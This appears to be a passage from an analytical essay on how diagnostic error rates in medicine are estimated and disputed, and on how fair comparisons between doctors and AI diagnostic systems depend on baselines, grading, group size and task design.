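The fiercest dispute concerns emergency departments. Newman-Toker, Peterson and colleagues (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, reviewed 279 studies for the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, a US government body. They estimated that emergency doctors misdiagnose 5.7% of visits and that about 250,000 Americans die each year as a result. Most of the 279 studies looked at particular diseases or symptoms. The overall rates came from just three, done in Spain, Switzerland and Canada, with 1,758 patients between them. The calculation multiplies each rate by the 130 million visits that Americans make to emergency departments every year:

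| Outcome | Where the rate comes from | Rate per visit | Published estimate for the US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any diagnostic error | 500 patients in Spain, 755 in Switzerland | 5.7% | 7.4 million |
| Preventable harm from an error | 10 of 503 patients in Canada | 2.0% | 2.6 million |
| Death from an error | 1 of the same 503 patients | 0.2% | 250,000 |
| Death or permanent disability | The death rate, scaled up by 1.4 to 1.7 | 0.3% | 371,000 |

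The error rate combines patients whom doctors sent home with patients whom they admitted. The Spanish researchers studied patients whom one hospital sent home in 2004. Of 32,523 patients, 250 came back unexpectedly within 72 hours with the same complaint, and in 20% of those cases the later diagnosis differed from the first. Among 250 similar patients who did not come back, 4% had a changed diagnosis. Since fewer than 1% of patients returned, the rate for all patients sent home was about 4.1%. The Swiss researchers compared the emergency diagnosis of 755 admitted patients with the diagnosis at discharge. The two differed in 42% of cases, and the difference mattered clinically in 12.3% of all cases.

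Newman-Toker and colleagues took a weighted average of 4.1% and 12.3%. They put the share of American emergency patients who are admitted at 12.4%, and weighting by that share gives 5.1% rather than 5.7%. Newman-Toker later cited the review for a rate of 5.2%. A difference of half a percentage point amounts to about 650,000 errors a year.

The death rate has a much weaker basis. In 2004, Canadian researchers enrolled adults from the high-acuity areas of two emergency departments and phoned them two weeks later. They found that diagnostic errors had harmed 10 patients, one of whom died of a tear in the wall of the aorta. One death in 503 patients is 0.2%, but with so few events, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.005% to 1.1%, or from about 6,500 to 1.4 million deaths a year.

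Newman-Toker and colleagues called that interval implausibly wide and replaced it with a "plausible range" of 0.1% to 0.4%, half to double their estimate. They justified the narrower range by comparing it with other data. The figure of 250,000 depends on those comparisons, so they deserve a closer look.

One comparison comes from Medicare, the government insurance programme for older Americans. Of 10 million patients over 65 whom emergency departments sent home without diagnosing a lethal condition, 0.12% died within a week. That is close to 0.2%, but it includes deaths from every cause, and people over 65 die far more often than the average emergency patient. It also leaves out later deaths and admitted patients, so it can neither confirm a rate of death from misdiagnosis nor set an upper limit on it.

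Another comparison starts from the Swiss study, in which 8.6% of the misdiagnosed patients died, against 3.8% of the others. The extra deaths come to 0.07% of all emergency visits. Newman-Toker and colleagues added a death rate for patients sent home, taken from the Spanish study, and arrived at 0.19% to 0.29%. The Spanish researchers recorded only three deaths, all among the 250 patients who came back, which is about 0.009% of the 32,523 patients in the study. Nearly all of the added rate therefore comes from assuming that misdiagnosed patients who stayed away died as often, or half as often, as those who returned. People probably returned because they were getting worse, so this seems likely to overstate the deaths.

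The third comparison is the most persuasive. About 3% of Danish patients die within 30 days of an emergency visit, so a 0.2% rate of death from misdiagnosis would mean that misdiagnosis causes 6.7% of those deaths. Autopsy studies suggest that misdiagnosis contributes to between 5% and 13% of hospital deaths. But the Danish rate can't apply directly to the United States, because 3% of 130 million visits is 3.9 million deaths, more than the 3.3 million Americans who died of all causes in 2022. Some of the excess is because one death can follow several visits. The autopsy figure also covers errors anywhere in a patient's care, not just in the emergency department.

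Together the comparisons make a death toll in the tens or hundreds of thousands believable, but they aren't precise enough to distinguish 50,000 from 250,000. Studies with a different design give a much lower figure. Three reviews of patients who came back to the same hospital found 4 deaths from misdiagnosis in 436,173 visits, which would mean about 1,200 deaths a year nationwide. Newman-Toker and colleagues rejected these reviews as severe undercounts, with good reason, because they miss anyone who died at home or went elsewhere.

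### The emergency physicians' objections

The American College of Emergency Physicians (ACEP) and other organizations in the specialty asked for the overall error rate to be removed from the review in their *Multi-Organizational Letter Regarding AHRQ Report on Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department* (2022). They thought it close to unconscionable to base a national death estimate on one patient who died nearly two decades earlier. They also argued that doctors in Spain and Switzerland don't represent American doctors well, because Spain had no specialist training in emergency medicine until 2011 and Switzerland still had none. A critique in the college's magazine, ACEP Now (2023), added that residents and other non-specialists saw nearly 90% of the patients in the Spanish study, and that only 2% of patients had a CT scan.

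Their other main objection was to the definition of error. An emergency doctor's job is to rule out whatever might kill the patient soon, stabilise them and pass them on. A doctor who rules out a heart attack and writes "chest pain" has done the job properly, even if a colleague with more time and tests later finds the cause. The Swiss researchers had themselves said that they were measuring discrepancies between diagnoses, not errors.

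Some of the review's own advisers agreed with the critics. In *The AHRQ Diagnostic Errors Study*, Pines (2022) said he had told Newman-Toker's team that the national estimates had "a fatal flaw" and should be removed. He thought it was meaningless to combine studies from different countries and decades that defined errors differently. ACEP Now also reported that Hardeep Singh, who studies diagnostic error at Baylor College of Medicine, complained of "'convenient' extrapolations and cherry picking", but that Mark Graber, another peer reviewer, thought the team had been honest about how few good studies existed. Jeremiah Schuur, a patient safety expert, said the figures would mean that an emergency doctor misses about one diagnosis per shift, which didn't match his experience.

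Newman-Toker and Robinson (2022) gave a conciliatory reply. They said their estimates for emergency departments were very similar to those for hospital wards and primary care, and called a rate of just 5.7% under such difficult conditions a testament to emergency doctors' skill. But they defended their estimate of the death toll. Freeman, in *ED Physicians Dispute Claims of High Diagnostic Error Rates*, quotes their letter to the *Wall Street Journal*, in which they said they had checked the 0.2% against several sources, including the autopsy studies, before extrapolating.

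The critics are right about the death toll, but their point about training is weaker than it looks. Newman-Toker and colleagues found no clear difference between American and foreign studies in how often doctors missed particular diseases, and the three hospital groups were all academic ones, which do better than average on some conditions. Schuur's point about shifts isn't decisive either, because doctors rarely find out about the diagnoses they missed. Whether the objection about definitions holds depends on what the number is for. A patient whose diagnosis comes too late suffers the same harm whether or not anyone was at fault, so a broad definition suits a study of patients' outcomes. But it is a bad way to measure doctors' skill, or to compare doctors with software that reads the file after all the test results are in.

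### The estimate of 795,000

Newman-Toker's team then tried a different route, which starts from diseases instead of visits. Newman-Toker, Nassery and colleagues (2023), in *Burden of serious harms from diagnostic error in the USA*, concentrated on vascular events such as strokes, infections and cancers, which account for about three-quarters of the serious harm from misdiagnosis. The calculation has three steps:

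1. About 13.7 million Americans a year get one of these diseases in a dangerous form.
2. On average, 4.4% of them die or suffer permanent disability because of a missed or late diagnosis, which is about 603,000 people.
3. These diseases cause 75.8% of all serious harm from misdiagnosis, and 603,000 divided by 0.758 is about 795,000.

Of the 795,000 people, about 371,000 die and 424,000 end up disabled. The team's plausible range for the total is 598,000 to 1,023,000. The total includes only harm from missed or delayed diagnoses, so it leaves out people who have unnecessary surgery for a cancer they don't have.

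This is a better estimate than the one for emergency departments because it uses large disease registries, hospital databases and dozens of studies of particular diseases. The weak part is the 4.4%. Few studies of missed diagnoses record what happened to the patients afterwards, so the team took a general figure, that 30.8% of diagnostic errors lead to death or permanent disability, and adjusted it for how serious each disease is. In an example from Marang-van de Mheen and colleagues, doctors miss a disease with a severity weight of 2 in 10% of the patients who have it, so 10% × 30.8% × 2 = 6.16% of those patients suffer serious harm.

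The 30.8% comes from five studies that recorded 374 serious harms from 1,216 errors. In two of them, researchers asked doctors to recall an error, and people tend to remember the worst ones. Two others selected records likely to contain harm. These four probably overstate the rate, while the fifth, which used voluntary incident reports, probably understates it. Marang-van de Mheen and her colleagues also doubted that missing a disease listed second on a hospital record does as much damage as missing the disease that brought the patient in. They preferred the team's more conservative figure of 549,000, which counts only main diagnoses, and advised saying that errors contributed to these harms rather than caused them.

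### What moves the numbers

In *Just how many diagnostic errors and harms are out there, really?* (2025), Newman-Toker described how estimates of harm from diagnostic errors in American hospitals had grown from 40,000–80,000 to about 250,000 and then to about 376,000 a year. He compared the problem to an iceberg that gets bigger every time someone dives deeper to measure it. But part of the growth comes from counting different outcomes. The oldest figure covers only deaths, the next covers harm of any severity, and the latest covers deaths and other severe harm.

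Estimates disagree mainly because studies count different things. In a study of 1,152 patients with blood clots, 19.9% waited more than a week for a diagnosis and 4.9% waited more than three weeks. Either figure could be reported as the error rate. The range widens further if mild conditions are counted. Doctors miss benign positional vertigo, a common and harmless cause of dizziness, more than 90% of the time, but hardly any study of errors counts these misses, because nothing in the patient's record shows that the diagnosis was wrong.

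The denominator matters at least as much, and choosing it selectively can make doctors look good or bad. Radiologists miss something on roughly 30% of X-rays that show an abnormality, but their error rate in ordinary practice is about 4%, because most X-rays are normal. Newman-Toker and colleagues give a more extreme example, spinal abscess, which is a rare infection. The same serious harms from missed abscesses amount to 61% of misdiagnosed cases, 34% of all abscess cases and 0.0005% of all healthcare visits.

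The measured error rate also depends on how long and how hard researchers look for errors. One Canadian group studied the same two emergency departments twice. When they phoned patients afterwards, they found harm from misdiagnosis in 10 of 503 patients, or 2.0%. When they only checked the records of patients who came back within a week, they found it in 15 of 13,495, or 0.11%. The phoned patients came from the high-acuity areas, so they were sicker, but that is unlikely to explain an 18-fold gap. In the Spanish study, patients who never returned accounted for 96% of the estimated errors. Crash statistics are also incomplete, because drivers don't report many minor collisions.

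Reviewers also disagree with one another. Two recent studies of hospital wards used similar methods but reported rates that differ by a factor of two, partly because one counted only errors that did harm. Anuj Dalal and colleagues reviewed 675 patients at a Boston hospital, followed them for 90 days and put the rate of harmful errors at 7.2%. *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (Marx, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) found errors in 15% of 347 patients at five Swiss hospitals, and harmful errors in 43 of them, or 12.4%. The rates of severe harm are closer, at 1.1% in Boston and 1.4% in Switzerland, although the two teams may not have defined it in quite the same way. This fits Newman-Toker's argument that researchers agree much better about deaths and disabilities than about what counts as an error.

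The two Swiss reviewers read every file independently. They agreed that 18 patients had suffered an error and disagreed about 48 others. Their agreement scored 0.43 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The Boston reviewers scored 0.52. After discussions with senior colleagues, the Swiss team counted 32 of the 48 disputed cases as errors, so the two reviewers had initially disagreed about most of the errors behind the 15% rate. The rate would have been about 5% if the team had counted only the errors both reviewers agreed on from the start, and 19% if it had counted every disputed case.

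Hindsight bias makes such judgments harsher, because the people making them know how the case turned out. In 1991 Robert Caplan, Karen Posner and Frederick Cheney gave 112 anaesthetists descriptions of cases in which a patient had come to harm. Some read that the injury was temporary and others that it was permanent, with everything else the same. The share who called the care appropriate was about 30 percentage points lower when the injury was permanent.

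One of the Swiss cases shows how hard it is to avoid hindsight bias. A patient arrived with a fever and a red, swollen leg with blood-filled blisters. The doctors diagnosed a skin infection, gave antibiotics and suspected a clot in the lung when the patient got worse overnight. The next morning surgeons operated for necrotising fasciitis, an infection that destroys the tissue under the skin. The reviewers recorded a delayed diagnosis and faulted the doctors for misreading the leg. They may have been right, but the blisters stand out much more to someone who knows the final diagnosis. Marx and colleagues had their reviewers read each file in chronological order, which should help, though nobody can judge a diagnosis wrong without learning the right one.

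Newman-Toker prefers methods that avoid such verdicts. One that he favours counts how many patients have a stroke soon after doctors send them home with a harmless diagnosis, such as an inner-ear problem. Any strokes above the normal rate for such patients are probably ones the doctors missed, and no reviewer has to decide who was to blame. The method finds only errors that lead to something serious, so its count is reliable but covers only a small part of the problem. He also suggests testing whether harm is preventable by trying to prevent it. Emergency departments adopted strict routines for chest pain, and doctors now miss only 1% to 2% of heart attacks. His editorial ends by urging people to stop arguing about the exact number of errors and start reducing them. That's sensible advice for hospitals, but comparing doctors with an AI system requires that number.

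### How the estimates reach AI research

Papers about medical AI often open with these estimates. *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients* (Sarvari and Al-fagih, 2025) says that medical errors are the third largest cause of death in the United States and that, among these, diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable 800,000 people a year. These claims are inconsistent, because the first goes back to Makary and Daniel's estimate of 251,000 deaths from medical errors of every kind, while the second goes back to an estimate that includes 371,000 deaths from diagnostic errors alone. Makary and Daniel counted only hospital patients, which may explain some of the gap. The abstract also says that 1 in 10 patients die because of a diagnostic error. The figure in the underlying research is about 1 in 10 deaths, which is far fewer people because most patients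 don't die.

Sarvari and Al-fagih then tested 21 language models on the records of 1,000 hospital admissions, and the best one found 97.4% of the diagnoses. They compared the models only with one another, but a reader who has just read how many people doctors harm may well conclude that the models do better. Comparing the best model's 2.6% miss rate with the 5.7% for emergency departments would even suggest that it makes less than half as many mistakes.

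That comparison would be wrong because the 2.6% is a share of diagnoses and the 5.7% is a share of visits. If a patient has ten diagnoses to find, and the model misses each one independently 2.6% of the time, it will miss at least one in about 23% of patients. The 2.6% also leaves out false alarms. Leaving them out was reasonable, because the reference standard came from hospital bills, which don't list every condition a patient has. But one of the prompts told the models to suggest as many diagnoses as possible, and a doctor who did that would also miss very little.

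The reference standard was also more forgiving than the one for the doctors. Another AI model decided which diagnoses could be inferred from the records, and only those counted. A related disease could count as correct if the data were not enough to distinguish the two. When a different AI model did the judging, a different system ranked first. In the emergency studies, anything a later doctor found counted against the earlier doctors, even if no one could have known it at the time. A fair comparison needs doctors and software to diagnose the same patients and be scored against the same reference standard, as in one study of emergency-room patients.

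### The same problem in counting AI errors

An AI system's error rate can be as hard to know as a doctor's. AI scribes are programs that listen to a medical consultation and draft the notes for the doctor to sign. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran three commercial scribes on the same 142 consultations, some recorded and some scripted, and got 565 notes. The errors they found included a physical examination in the notes of a telephone call and a patient given the name of a chemotherapy drug, Gemzar, because the real name was inaudible.

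To count the errors, an AI model first searched every note for possible errors and kept 5,898 that it rated important enough. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each one, and a third model settled disagreements. The reviewing models were told to reject a suspected error if there was any defensible reason to. Only 618 remained, but they were spread across 31.3% of the notes.

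Fox and colleagues then had the stricter of the two models recheck the 1,295 suspected errors in 115 of the notes. This time the model was told to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want to correct before signing, even if it was minor or arguable. The notes, transcripts, model and settings stayed the same.

| Who reviewed the 1,295 suspected errors | Errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
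|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Other company's model, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models, with a third to settle ties | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

Changing one instruction from strict to lenient raised the share of notes judged faulty from 28% to 97%. The lenient review upheld every error that the full panel had upheld and added 889 more, so the two standards are consistent but set different thresholds for an error. The change also affected how the products compared. Reviewers upheld suspected errors 4.5 times as often for the worst scribe as for the best under the strict instruction, but only 1.2 times as often under the lenient one, and the two worse products swapped ranks.

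Two doctors checked small samples without knowing what the models had decided. They confirmed 32 of the 33 errors they saw from the final list, which suggests that the strict count contains few false alarms. But they also judged all 13 rejected cases in the samples to be real errors, so their standard was closer to the lenient one. This doesn't settle which rate is right, because the 13 came from cases that the panel had rated important, and doctors asked to check for errors may be inclined to agree that they have found one. Fox and colleagues don't think either rate is the true one.

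Fox and colleagues didn't put any doctors' notes through the same process, so their 31.3% can't show on its own whether AI scribes are worse than people. They mention a study by a company that sells AI scribe software, in which reviewers found made-up content in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the notes doctors wrote for the same consultations. The 31% looks much less alarming next to the doctors' 20%. The doctors' notes would presumably also have done much worse under Fox and colleagues' lenient instruction.

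## Which people should stand for "humans"?

The result of a comparison can depend as much on which people are tested as on the machine. Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues (2026), in *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, tested MIRA, a program that questions a simulated patient, orders tests from the real patient's records and names a diagnosis. MIRA got 87.8% of 311 cases right. Four board-certified specialists got 78.1% right on the same cases, and a mixed group of four residents (doctors still in training) and two specialists got 71.1%. The specialists made 1.8 times as many errors as MIRA, and the mixed group made 2.4 times as many.

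The first version of the study had only the mixed group, according to the reviewers' reports in the *Peer Review File* (2026). One referee complained that none of its members was a board-certified emergency physician. Ferber and colleagues replied that Germany has no board certification in emergency medicine, but they recruited the four specialists anyway. Residents two to four years into their training do most of the daily work in German emergency departments, with specialists supervising. Both baselines are defensible, because the mixed group resembles the doctors a German patient would probably meet and the specialists show what more experienced doctors can do.

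### Seven possible baselines

| Who stands for "humans" | Question the comparison answers |
|---|---|
| An untrained person | Can the system match someone with no special preparation? |
| The average worker | Would a typical employee make more errors or fewer? |
| A specialist | Does the system perform as well as people trained for this task? |
| The best specialist | Does anyone still do it better? |
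| A committee | Does the system match what several people can achieve together? |
| Whoever would otherwise do the job | Should this hospital, court or company use the system? |
| Nobody | Is the system better than no help at all? |

Untrained people are cheap to recruit, but they can make a test look much harder than it is. Kang and colleagues gave recruits from an online panel 96 two-choice questions from V\*, a test of finding small details in large pictures. Even when the recruits read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they got only 60.6% right, compared with a published human score of 98.95%. They couldn't zoom in, which probably explains much of the gap. A program that scored 80% would do far better than these recruits but fall far short of the published human score.

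The average worker and the specialist are often different people, as in the German emergency departments. The best specialist can be hard to identify. The better of the two ImageNet annotators had practised on far more photographs, and the best psychologist in Goldberg's study differed between hospitals. Some human standards are ideals rather than measurements, such as the "careful and competent" driver in British law on self-driving vehicles.

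The replacement baseline can vary between users of the same product. Kristen Panthagani, a doctor training in emergency medicine, writes in *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?* (You Can Know Things) that one in three people turn to AI with health questions, many because of the cost of care. For someone who would never have seen a doctor, the baseline is nobody, and a mediocre chatbot may be an improvement. But Panthagani worries about people who stay home instead of going to the emergency room because they think a chatbot is just as good. For them, the baseline is an emergency doctor. A company that counts only the first group will overstate how much good its chatbot does.

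### An emergency-room test with two doctors

The best-known recent comparison of this kind is *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, April 2026), which reports six experiments on OpenAI language models. One experiment used the records of 76 randomly selected real emergency patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, all of whom had been admitted to a medical ward or intensive care.

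The researchers divided each record into three stages. The first contained what a triage nurse knows when a patient arrives, such as age, main complaint, vital signs and the nurse's note. The second added the emergency doctor's notes, the physical examination, laboratory results and scan reports. The third added the hospital team's admission notes. At each stage, OpenAI's o1 model, the older GPT-4o and two experienced specialists in internal medicine each listed up to five possible diagnoses.

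In *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, an earlier version of the paper, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024) had two other internists, both members of the research team, set the reference standard. They read each patient's full record, including follow-up visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. Because doctors and language models write differently, software then hid the source of each list by reducing it to plain disease names and spelling out abbreviations. The same two internists graded the lists from 0 to 5 without knowing who had written them. They also tried to guess the source of each list, and one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%.

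A list counted as right if it scored 4 or 5, which means that it contained the exact diagnosis or something very close. The numbers of patients are in brackets:

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage | 67.1% (51) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| After the emergency doctor's evaluation | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

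The differences were statistically significant at the first two stages but not at admission, where o1 was only two patients ahead of Doctor 1, who was seven ahead of Doctor 2. A study that recruited only Doctor 1 would have found a near tie at admission, while one that recruited only Doctor 2 would have found o1 ahead by 12 points.

OpenAI released o1 in December 2024, and its newer models are much stronger, so the scores are weak evidence of how current models compare with doctors. But the design problems would be the same with any model.

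### Were they the right doctors?

Many headlines reported that AI had beaten emergency-room doctors. Panthagani objected that both doctors in the study were internists. Emergency doctors get far more practice than internists at listing possible diagnoses from very little information. She also pointed out that o1 did better than the internists at the two stages that emergency doctors normally handle, but not at admission, which internists normally handle. NPR and TechCrunch later changed their headlines.

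The pattern across the stages fits her explanation, but it also fits another. A critic writing as allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, attributes the shrinking lead to the growing amount of information. By the third stage, the file includes the admitting doctors' own assessment and plan, which gives every reader a good head start. Distinguishing between the two explanations would require testing emergency doctors.

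Choosing internists also makes some sense. All 76 patients ended up on a medical ward or in medical intensive care, where internists usually take over, so it would be natural to ask one for a second opinion at admission. This reason is much weaker at triage.

Panthagani's second objection is the one that emergency physicians made to Newman-Toker's estimates, that their first job is to rule out whatever could kill the patient. Their five guesses about chest pain will therefore favour a heart attack over heartburn, even though heartburn is more common, and if the patient turns out to have heartburn, the list is wrong by the study's standard. This complicates her first objection, because under the same scoring, emergency physicians who worked that way might well have scored lower than the internists, which would have widened o1's lead.

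She suggests counting how often the model misses deadly conditions instead. Brodeur and colleagues did something similar in another experiment, using written teaching cases. For 18 of these cases, earlier researchers had listed the diagnoses a doctor must not miss. An early version of o1 typically named 92% of them from the triage information, not significantly more than GPT-4, senior doctors or residents did. With only 18 cases, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate difference in either direction, but it did not show the clear lead found in the main experiment.

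Her third objection is that the model was "fed" the emergency team's work. It didn't interview or examine anyone, or decide which tests to order. The two internists read the same notes, so neither side had an advantage. But this setup limits what the result means, because neither the model nor the internists were doing an emergency doctor's job. The study also left out patients whom the hospital sent home, who make up the large majority of emergency patients.

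Brodeur and colleagues concede much of this. They call the experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that emergency decisions often centre on how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately, rather than on the exact diagnosis. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told Narang (2026), in *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, that the study aimed to check whether the models' diagnostic skill on written test cases carries over to real clinical data. He imagines the software as a second set of eyes. In Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors*, he accepts that the software probably wouldn't have done so well on the records of a patient who had spent a month in hospital.

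The design is good for that purpose. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation exemplary, citing the blinded comparison on real cases. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey praised the paper but thought the press release too optimistic because of the phrase "emergency room decisions", when the task was to offer a second opinion. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield wanted to know which patients the model got wrong, since its errors might be concentrated among the elderly or people with unusual symptoms.

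If the system is meant to give second opinions, the most useful baseline is the first opinion, but the published scores only compare second opinions with one another. A second opinion is worth having only if it corrects the first more often than it misleads. Only a nurse had seen these patients at triage, but an emergency doctor had assessed each of them by the second stage, and the admitting doctors had done so by the third. An internist's second opinion would be the replacement baseline only in a hospital that already asks for one.

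Some researchers use the treating doctors as the baseline, which puts the people who do the work into the comparison. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* discusses a study of K Health, an AI tool for online urgent-care visits. The study compared the tool's initial recommendations with the doctors' final ones. However, the tool had already gathered information from the patients, so the baseline is doctors who had the tool's help.

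### Doctors scored in earlier studies

Brodeur and colleagues describe a baseline of hundreds of physicians, but only two doctors took part in the emergency-room comparison. In the other five experiments, as allenlimd points out, the researchers compared the model with doctors tested in earlier studies. The largest group came from a 2021 study in which 553 practitioners, including 61 nurse practitioners and physician assistants, estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test. The paper's widest gap between the model and doctors, on questions about how to manage a patient's care, also depends on doctors from an earlier trial.

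Reusing old results can give researchers a sample that would be hard to afford in a new study. The 553 practitioners were nationally representative, so they are a much better guide to the average clinician than two volunteers from one hospital. According to the allenlimd critique, the earlier doctors had faced different cases, but in most of these experiments the researchers gave the model the same cases.

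The graders were different, though, which can matter. In the emergency-room experiment, the two graders gave the same score to only 54% of the lists. This did little harm because both graded the doctors and the models, so a strict grader was strict with everyone. When one team grades the doctors and another grades the model a year or two later, any difference in strictness looks like a difference in ability. Using the same scoring guide reduces the problem, but graders can still interpret it differently.

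The earlier doctors may also have worked under conditions that the model never faced. One of the older trials, described in Stanford HAI's *Can AI Improve Medical Diagnostic Accuracy?*, gave 50 doctors an hour to work through up to six complex cases. Half of them had help from GPT-4. The other half had only ordinary references and completed 119 cases in total, an average of fewer than five each. Their median score was 74%, against 97% for the early version of o1. After adjusting for differences between cases and doctors, Brodeur and colleagues estimated the gap at 20 points. With only six cases, the 95% confidence interval ran from just below zero to 41, so the gap was not statistically significant.

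### What a committee does to the baseline

Groups usually make fewer errors than individuals, as with Goldberg's psychologists and the people predicting reoffending. A study can therefore set a stronger human baseline by combining the same people's answers.

*Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Prem, Kuppa and colleagues, 2026) shows how large this effect can be. For its exam, MedEvalArena, six leading language models from late 2025 wrote difficult multiple-choice questions for doctors, voted on which were valid, and then all answered the 300 they had accepted. Five board-certified doctors answered a sample of 90. One doctor answered each of 30 questions. Two doctors separately answered each of the other 60, and if only one was right, a third answered without seeing their answers. The human side was counted as right on these 60 questions if most of the doctors who answered were right.

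The doctors scored 73.3% on the questions with one doctor and 91.7% on the questions with two. Prem and colleagues combined these into an overall human score of 85.6%.

Part of the 18-point gap could be luck, because the two sets contained different questions. The published counts allow a better check, using only the 60 questions that two doctors answered:

1. The first two doctors agreed on 41 questions and disagreed on 19, and the final human answer was right on 55.
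2. The third doctor can have rescued at most 19 questions, so the first two must both have been right on at least 36. They agreed on only 41, so they can't both have been right on more than that.
3. Each disagreement adds one right answer and one wrong one. Of their 120 individual answers, between 91 and 101 were therefore right, which is 76% to 84%.

So adjudication did raise the human score, by somewhere between 8 and 16 points on the same questions. Asking a third doctor only when two disagree gives the same result as a majority vote among three, because the third vote can't change anything when the first two agree. If each of three people is right with probability *p*, and their mistakes are unrelated, the majority is right with probability

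3*p*² − 2*p*³

For *p* = 80% this gives 89.6%. For *p* = 40% it gives 35.2%, so a vote lowers accuracy on questions that most people get wrong. The gain also shrinks if people tend to make the same mistakes. Two people who are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated mistakes, would agree on 68% of questions. These doctors agreed on 41 of 60, also 68%, so their mistakes don't seem to have overlapped much.

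Prem and colleagues also pooled the models' answers. They counted a question as correct for the models if at least three of the six answered it correctly, so a three-three tie counted as correct. The pooled models scored 94.4%.

| Who answered | Questions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| One doctor | 30 | 73.3% |
| First two doctors, counted individually | 60 | 76% to 84% |
| Two doctors, with a third if they disagreed | 60 | 91.7% |
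| Published human score, mixing both methods | 90 | 85.6% |
| One model, average of the six | 300 | 88.2% |
| Six models pooled | 90 | 94.4% |

The rows cover different questions, so small differences between them mean little, but the general pattern is clear. A single model beat a single doctor, probably by 5 to 15 points. A committee of doctors came within about 3 points of the committee of models. The published gap, 85.6% against 94.4%, falls between these because it compares six models with a single doctor on a third of the questions and with a committee on the rest.

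The fairest comparison depends on how the work is done. Most patients see one doctor at a time, so for them a committee's answer overstates how well people perform. A committee is a reasonable baseline where several specialists already review each case. Cost also matters. Each of the six models cost at most $9.27 to run on all 300 questions, while a second and third doctor each cost nearly as much as the first. A hospital that could in practice use six models and one doctor should compare the pooled models with the single doctor.

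The exam may have favoured the models because they chose the questions themselves, so a question that most of them misunderstood might never have been included. The six models averaged 98.3% on the 79 questions that all of them gave top marks for medical accuracy. The doctors flagged 17 of their 90 questions as possibly wrong or illogical, but another doctor reviewed those 17 and upheld the official answer each time.

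### How many people, and how to report them

Prem and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the pooled models and the doctors. The gap was 9 points, and they had designed the comparison to detect a gap of 14 or 15. They estimate that detecting a gap of 3 points would take more than 2,600 questions and 4,500 answers from doctors, or 900 from each of the five. Few doctors would agree to that, so small differences between people and machines will often stay unresolved.

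Testing people on more questions or patients doesn't reduce the uncertainty that comes from testing only a few people. Suppose that doctors' true accuracy varies with a standard deviation of 8 points, so that most are within 8 points of the average. The average of two randomly chosen doctors could then be 11 points away from the average of all doctors, even if each of them diagnosed a million patients. With 20 doctors, the margin falls to about 3.5 points. The 76 patients in the emergency-room experiment therefore provide some evidence about those two internists, but very little about internists in general.

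Luck also makes people look more different than they are. Imagine 20 equally good doctors who each have an 80% chance of getting any case right. On a test with 76 cases, the best of them will typically score about 88% and the worst about 71%. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the best doctor was outstanding and the worst one dangerous. To find out how much doctors really differ, researchers have to subtract the variation that chance alone would produce:

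true variance ≈ observed variance − *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*

Here *p* is the average accuracy and *n* is the number of cases each doctor judged. In this example, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of 4.6 points. If the doctors' scores had a standard deviation of 6 points, the real differences between them would have a standard deviation of only about 4. Testing the same people again on new cases is a more direct way to check for real differences, and is roughly what Meehl wanted in 1954.

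The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to give statistics on how the people performed, and to justify summarizing the human scores with anything other than the mean or the measure used for the model. A developer who compares a model's average with the best human score therefore has to explain why. Kang and colleagues also recommend reporting how many people answered each question and how much they agreed. Their study had a median of only six online answers per question under each viewing condition, which is enough for an overall average but too few to tell much about any single question.

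For small groups, the simplest solution is to publish every person's score. Shankar and colleagues did this for their five ImageNet annotators, so readers can see that the best and worst were more than five points apart. For larger groups, readers would get most of what they need from the median, the range and the share of people whom the system beat.

It also matters whether researchers average people's scores or their answers. In the study with 553 practitioners, clinicians' estimates of the same probability varied much more widely than the models' did. Suppose a patient's true chance of having a disease is 30%, and one doctor says 10% and another says 50%. The average of their answers is exactly right, but each doctor was wrong by 20 points, and the patient will probably see only one of them.

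## Which tasks, tools and scoring rules make the comparison fair?

A comparison between doctors and an AI system can depend as much on the cases, what both may look up and how their answers are scored as on which doctors take part. King and Nori (2025) reported in *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* that a Microsoft system correctly diagnosed up to 85% of a set of difficult medical cases, while a group of physicians got 20% right. The physicians had a median of 12 years in practice, so their low score probably reflects the cases and working conditions more than their ability.

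### Microsoft's diagnosis test

The cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, which regularly publishes accounts of how hospital doctors worked out what was wrong with a puzzling patient. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, turned 304 of these accounts, published between 2017 and 2025, into the Sequential Diagnosis Benchmark. In most medical tests of AI, the model reads the whole case at once. In this one, the doctor or AI system has to decide what to find out:

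1. The doctor or system reads two or three sentences about the patient. One case begins with a 52-year-old man who had a fever, failing lungs and cloudy patches on a scan.
2. On each turn, the doctor or system asks questions, orders tests or gives a final diagnosis, which ends the case.
3. A language model called the gatekeeper replies. It has the full published case, including the diagnosis, but its instructions are to reveal only what a real doctor would learn from that question or test, and to refuse vague requests.
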